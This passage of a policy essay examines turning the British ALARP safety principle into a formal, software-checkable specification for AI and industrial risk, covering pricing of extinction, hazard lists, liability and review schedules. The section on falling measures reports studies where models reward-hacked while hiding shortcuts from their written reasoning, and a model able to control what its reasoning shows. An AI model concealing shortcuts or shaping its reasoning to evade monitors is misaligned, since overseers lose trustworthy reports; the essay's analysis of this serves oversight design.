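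They treat risk as ALARP once further verification costs more than the benefit it brings. A developer could use the same calculation to decide when to stop looking for safer designs, which comparing a design with every available option doesn't settle. To match British law, the calculation would need a disproportion factor, so that the developer kept looking even after the cost of searching exceeded the benefit. The result also depends on which models the developer considers. If it considers only one, no test result can change its choice, so the calculated value of testing that model is zero.

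## What a formal specification leaves out

Given a list of alternatives, a monetary value for each death and an estimate of every risk, a computer can check that design C satisfies a formula for ALARP. People have to supply those inputs, keep them up to date and answer for them if somebody dies. Only some of that work can be written into the specification as further rules.

### New safeguards and unlisted hazards

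The legal duty has no fixed list of safety measures, so a firm that lawfully built design C may have to add a sensor invented decades later. A specification can allow for this by requiring a new check whenever someone adds a measure to the list. The check is short because the verifier only has to compare the existing design with the new measure.

Whether a safety measure is compulsory depends on when it becomes available. At the start of the plant's 50-year life, removing all of design C's remaining risk justifies spending up to £316,000. After 25 years, half of the expected deaths still lie ahead, so the maximum justified spending is £158,000. A sensor that removes three-quarters of the risk is then compulsory if it costs less than about £119,000. With 15 years left, that threshold is about £71,000. A £100,000 sensor would be compulsory in year 25 and optional in year 35. Software could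 work this out, but somebody has to hear about the sensor, judge whether it works and put it on the list.

Hazards are harder to list than safeguards. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on how to identify dangerous situations for self-driving cars. Zhang and colleagues argue that a self-driving car can follow its specification perfectly and still be unsafe, contrary to what engineering for electronic faults assumes, because it may meet conditions that nobody specified, such as an incomplete road sign. Companies usually respond to this risk by restricting where and when the car may drive itself, but Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines those conditions completely. The problem is harder for a general-purpose AI assistant, because its developer cannot restrict it to such narrow conditions.

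Someone also has to decide what counts as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal in an AI model becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or sooner. They also describe a developer who trains a model on people's ratings of its answers to stop it from giving out weapons information, and accepts that the training may make the model more sycophantic. If the specification counted only the weapons risk, the training would seem to have no downside.

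Other effects fall outside the firm, and dutyholders must reduce only the risks they control. Fingleton gives the example of a delayed safety improvement at a dockyard that makes operations at sea less safe, and notes that nobody has a duty to keep the combined risk ALARP. He wants the Ministry of Defence to take on that duty for nuclear submarines and warheads. Similarly, an AI developer's strict filter could drive some users to a rival with a weaker one, and no regulator has a duty to consider the combined risk.

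Who writes the list of safeguards matters as much as how often it changes. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) objected that the European Commission's draft would let a vaguely defined "state of the art" determine how much risk society bears. The same would happen if the leading AI companies wrote the list based on their own current practice.

### Answering for the decision afterwards

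A specification that fails every unproved design reproduces the burden of proof, but it cannot determine how a court will rule years later. In *Baker*, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court reached opposite conclusions about the same factories. Fingleton found that lawyers still disagree about whether Lord Mance's criticism of the gross disproportion test in that case is binding. A firm that relied on his criticism could hold a valid certificate for design B and then face a court that expected design C.

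An accident is also evidence that the specification was wrong. Suppose a regulator is 99% confident in a certificate that puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000, and sees a 1% chance that the analysts missed something and the true risk is 50 times higher. If an accident happens in the first year, the odds that they missed something are 0.01 × 50 to 0.99 × 1, a probability of about one in three. A court that reopens the analysis after a death may be judging with hindsight, but the accident is also evidence that the verifier did not have.

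Parliament could make the certificate conclusive, so that any firm holding one had met its duty. Nobody would then be liable for a hazard missing from the model, and firms would have little reason to look for such hazards. It would be better to treat the certificate as strong evidence that an opponent could rebut by showing that the inputs were wrong. The firm would get credit for having done its calculation before the accident, as *Edwards* requires, and would still have a reason to keep the inputs accurate.

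Firms would lose some certainty under this arrangement, which is a real drawback. Fingleton complains that regulators are often happy to tell an operator that a plant is not good enough but unwilling to say what would be. A formal specification would at least require them to commit to an answer in advance. Regulators also disagree with one another, and the UK government plans to legislate for a Nuclear Commission that would settle such disputes in the nuclear industry. If several regulators had a say in an AI system's specification, one of them, or a body like the Commission, would need to make the final decision.

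### Pricing human extinction

The comparison and the price both need a money value for harm. At £2m a life, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be valued at £16 quadrillion, nearly 200 times the world's annual output. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth £16bn before applying any disproportion factor.

That sum follows from valuing a death at £2m, which amounts to valuing a one-in-a-million cut in one person's risk at £2. For 8 billion people, that comes to £16bn. But £2 is a British figure, and for some of those people it is a day's income. The calculation also leaves out everybody not yet born, and including them could multiply the total many times over.

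Feakins and colleagues suggest ALARP partly because it would let a company deploy a model despite a tiny chance of existential catastrophe, whose severity "would appear to be infinite".

With an infinite loss, the arithmetic gives the opposite answer. Any reduction in the probability of an infinite loss, however tiny, averts an infinite expected harm, so no cost is disproportionate. The company must adopt every safeguard that helps at all, and if never deploying is an option, it must choose that. If the analyst instead subtracts the expected loss of one design from that of another, both are infinite and the difference is undefined.

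So ALARP can help only if somebody puts a finite price on extinction. At £16 quadrillion, the test does give answers.

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Most the company must spend, factor of 1 | Most the company must spend, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £16tn | £160tn |
| 1 in a million | £16bn | £160bn |
| 1 in a billion | £16m | £160m |
| 1 in a trillion | £16,000 | £160,000 |

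Putting a finite price on extinction can also justify going ahead. Suppose that delaying a model by a month would postpone medical advances that save a million lives a year. The delay would lead to about 83,000 deaths, valued at £167bn. With a disproportion factor of 1, the company would have to wait only if the delay cut the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 96,000. With a factor of 10, it would have to wait if the cut were at least 1 in 960,000.

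Nobody can estimate such probabilities well. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described its estimates of harm from severe biological, chemical and nuclear scenarios as "highly uncertain", for lack of historical data, and used them mainly to decide which scenarios deserved attention. There is no historical data on human extinction. One careful analyst might estimate that a £1bn safeguard cuts the risk by one in a million, and another that it cuts the risk by one in a billion. At a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to adopt the safeguard under the first estimate but could refuse it under the second.

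Feakins and colleagues may have in mind a responsible person who judges that a company has done enough, rather than an analyst who calculates expected losses. People can make that judgement without putting a price on extinction, but a verifier cannot. The suggestion is therefore reasonable for a safety case that people will read, but it does not carry over to a formal specification.

One alternative is to leave extinction out of the price and set a separate ceiling on its probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions "risk bearing capacity", the risk an organisation can take without jeopardising its stability or long-term goals, which could support such a ceiling. Humanity has no capacity to bear its own extinction, but that does not determine how low the ceiling should be. Extending an existing rule does not help either. The Dutch criterion for large accidents,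 0.001 divided by the square of the number of deaths, would allow a yearly chance of extinction of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³, which no analysis could demonstrate.

A specification that set only a ceiling would turn it into an allowance. To require further reduction without putting a price on risk, the specification could make the company spend, say, a tenth of each model's development budget on reducing this one risk. Software can check how much the company has spent, but not whether the spending reduced the risk.

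Koessler and colleagues write that setting an acceptable level of risk requires choosing how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about the harms and benefits. They add that each choice reflects an ethical view, and that some criteria depend on whether the people affected have consented. A verifier can apply a ceiling or a price, but people have to choose it first, preferably through a government that voters can remove.

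### When the measure falls and the harm does not

A specification can refer only to things that somebody measures or models, and pressure on a measurement can change it without changing the harm. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example of this from a small Google training run that was not part of any production model. The report accompanies *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which sets out the company's approach to safety for Gemini 4 Argon.

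The model could earn reward through shortcuts that did not do the task properly, which is called reward hacking. Google meant to penalise these shortcuts but accidentally also penalised the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Over the run, hacking-related language in that reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

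If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have wrongly inferred a large improvement, and someone counting admitted shortcuts a small one.

A duty to keep reducing risk can make this problem worse than a fixed limit does. Once a model passes a fixed limit, the developer gains nothing from lowering the measured risk further, but if the developer is charged for the remaining risk, each further reduction in the measurement lowers the charge, whether or not the harm falls. If a real fix costs £100,000 and a change that hides the risk costs £10,000, an optimiser that depends on the measurement will hide the risk, and a higher disproportion factor raises the reward for doing so.

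A specification can partly address this by forbidding any reward or penalty that depends on the written reasoning, and by requiring a second measurement that the developer never uses in training. Google's policy is already not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Neither rule is complete. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour. The penalty was not aimed at mentions of cheating, yet the models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described honest attempts. Without the penalty, misbehaviour outside the training tasks was more common.

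Researchers may not know that a measurement is unreliable until much later. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Cheng (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability did not yet exist. A specification written at the time could have relied on a monitor that read the model's reasoning, and the verifier would have had no reason to object. People have to keep checking measurements against actual harm, including by investigating incidents that the monitors missed.

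### A duty with no stopping point

British habitat law shows what can happen when a duty has no cost test. Developers near a protected site must show beyond reasonable scientific doubt that they will not harm it, and according to Fingleton the courts give them little scope to treat an impact as too small to matter. In one case, the loss of 0.54% of a habitat counted as an adverse effect. The HS2 railway spent £100m on a tunnel to shield about 300 bats, or more than £300,000 a bat. At the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, the fish protection systems cost £700m. Based on figures Fingleton reports from the developer's modelling, they would save about 550 fish a year, nearly all of them twaite shad, at roughly £21,000 a fish over 60 years.

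Fingleton chose these cases to make an argument, and conservationists would value a rare population differently. But the cases show that a duty can keep requiring spending when nobody is allowed to weigh the cost.

ALARP does let people weigh cost, and a formula captures this part of the duty best. In the plant example, a firm at the limit has 0.5 expected deaths to avert. At £2m per death averted and a factor of at most 10, the firm never has to spend more than £10m on safety measures, excluding the cost of analysis, however many new measures people invent. That maximum can rise only if somebody finds that the risk is larger than the firm thought.

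The same formula sets almost no limit on spending to prevent extinction. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000, a developer might have to spend a total of £16tn.

A list of measures that updates itself can also remove the point at which a company may stop reducing risk. British regulators lowered their dose objectives in 2006 because the industry had improved, and software that copied the safest company's practices into everybody's list could tighten requirements in the same way every month. Requiring each new measure to pass the cost test before it becomes compulsory would prevent this. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* recommended ALARP for a similar reason, as a "third way" between the Commission's "as far as possible" and the European Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". Neither phrase includes cost, and the final Act kept the Parliament's technical feasibility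 standard.

The UK government's response to Fingleton contains a simpler stopping rule, under which a decision should not go ahead if it adds cost and delay with little meaningful benefit. An inspector can apply that rule as written, but someone would have to put a number on "little" before a verifier could check it.

### Keeping people in the process

A regulator that kept the list of safeguards could also list hazards and let software do the checking. Safety engineers already keep hazard logs, which record each danger and who must deal with it, and Feakins and colleagues think AI developers' published tests and safety reports are a good start on one. If a regulator covered 200 AI systems, added one safeguard a month to the list and spent £20,000 checking it against each system, the checks would cost a manageable £48m a year. Many checks would be unnecessary, because a safeguard can be rejected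 immediately if it costs more than removing all the remaining risk would be worth.

Firms would treat the list as complete, as they often do with relevant good practice, so the legal duty would have to stay in force for measures not on the list. The regulator would also depend on firms for much of its knowledge, and would be slow to hear about safeguards they had decided not to use.

Rules about a system's structure can protect against errors in the probabilities, as aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic does. An AI specification could require at least two independent safeguards against each severe harm, whatever the calculated risk of relying on one. Developers would have to pay for a second safeguard even where it added little, and users would face more refusals and delays. Two filters built from the same model may fail on the same input, so the developer would have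 to show that the safeguards are independent. A developer could still escape the rule by classing a harm as less severe, as Boeing did with MCAS. Software can easily check some structural rules, and an automatic check of the training code might have caught Google's accidental penalty, though it would not have caught the side effect of the drift penalty.

Approvals could also expire. Feakins and colleagues repeat an old criticism of safety cases that become "shelf-ware", which engineers write once and never open again. How often to review depends on what a review costs and how quickly the analysis goes out of date. Suppose each review costs R, and the yearly harm from newly discovered problems grows by h for every year without one. The average yearly cost of reviewing every T years is then

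R/T + hT/2

and the cheapest interval is T = √(2R/h). If a review costs £1m and h is £8m, the best interval is six months. Multiplying the harm by a disproportion factor of 5 shortens it to about 12 weeks.

Small increases in risk can add up over repeated approvals, as they can at American reactors. If each six-monthly review accepted a system 5% riskier than the version before, the risk would be 63% higher after five years. Reviewers should therefore compare each version's risk with a fixed level as well as with the previous version's. They will also find it hard to refuse a system that millions of people already use.

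Finally, people could review any system whose calculated risk is close to the limit. In the plant example, if the trigger for review were half the limit, an engineer would review design A and the cheaper variant without the relief valve, but not designs B and C. A firm that wanted to avoid the delay of a review would then aim for a risk just below the trigger, treating the trigger as the new allowance.

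A regulator can avoid a sharp cutoff by choosing systems for review at random, with a probability equal to the share of the limit they use. Design A would face a 90% chance of review, B 30%, C 10% and D 1%. If a review cost the firm £1m in fees and delay, the expected total cost would be £0.9m for A, £0.8m for B and £1.4m for C, so even a firm with no duty to reduce risk further would choose B. The regulator would spend most of its time on the riskiest designs.

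This method's main weakness is that it depends on the calculated risk. If the model of the plant leaves out an accident, a dangerous design can appear to use 1% of the limit and will almost never reach a reviewer. To catch such designs, regulators would have to inspect some systems with low calculated risk as closely as the others, and most of those inspections would find nothing.
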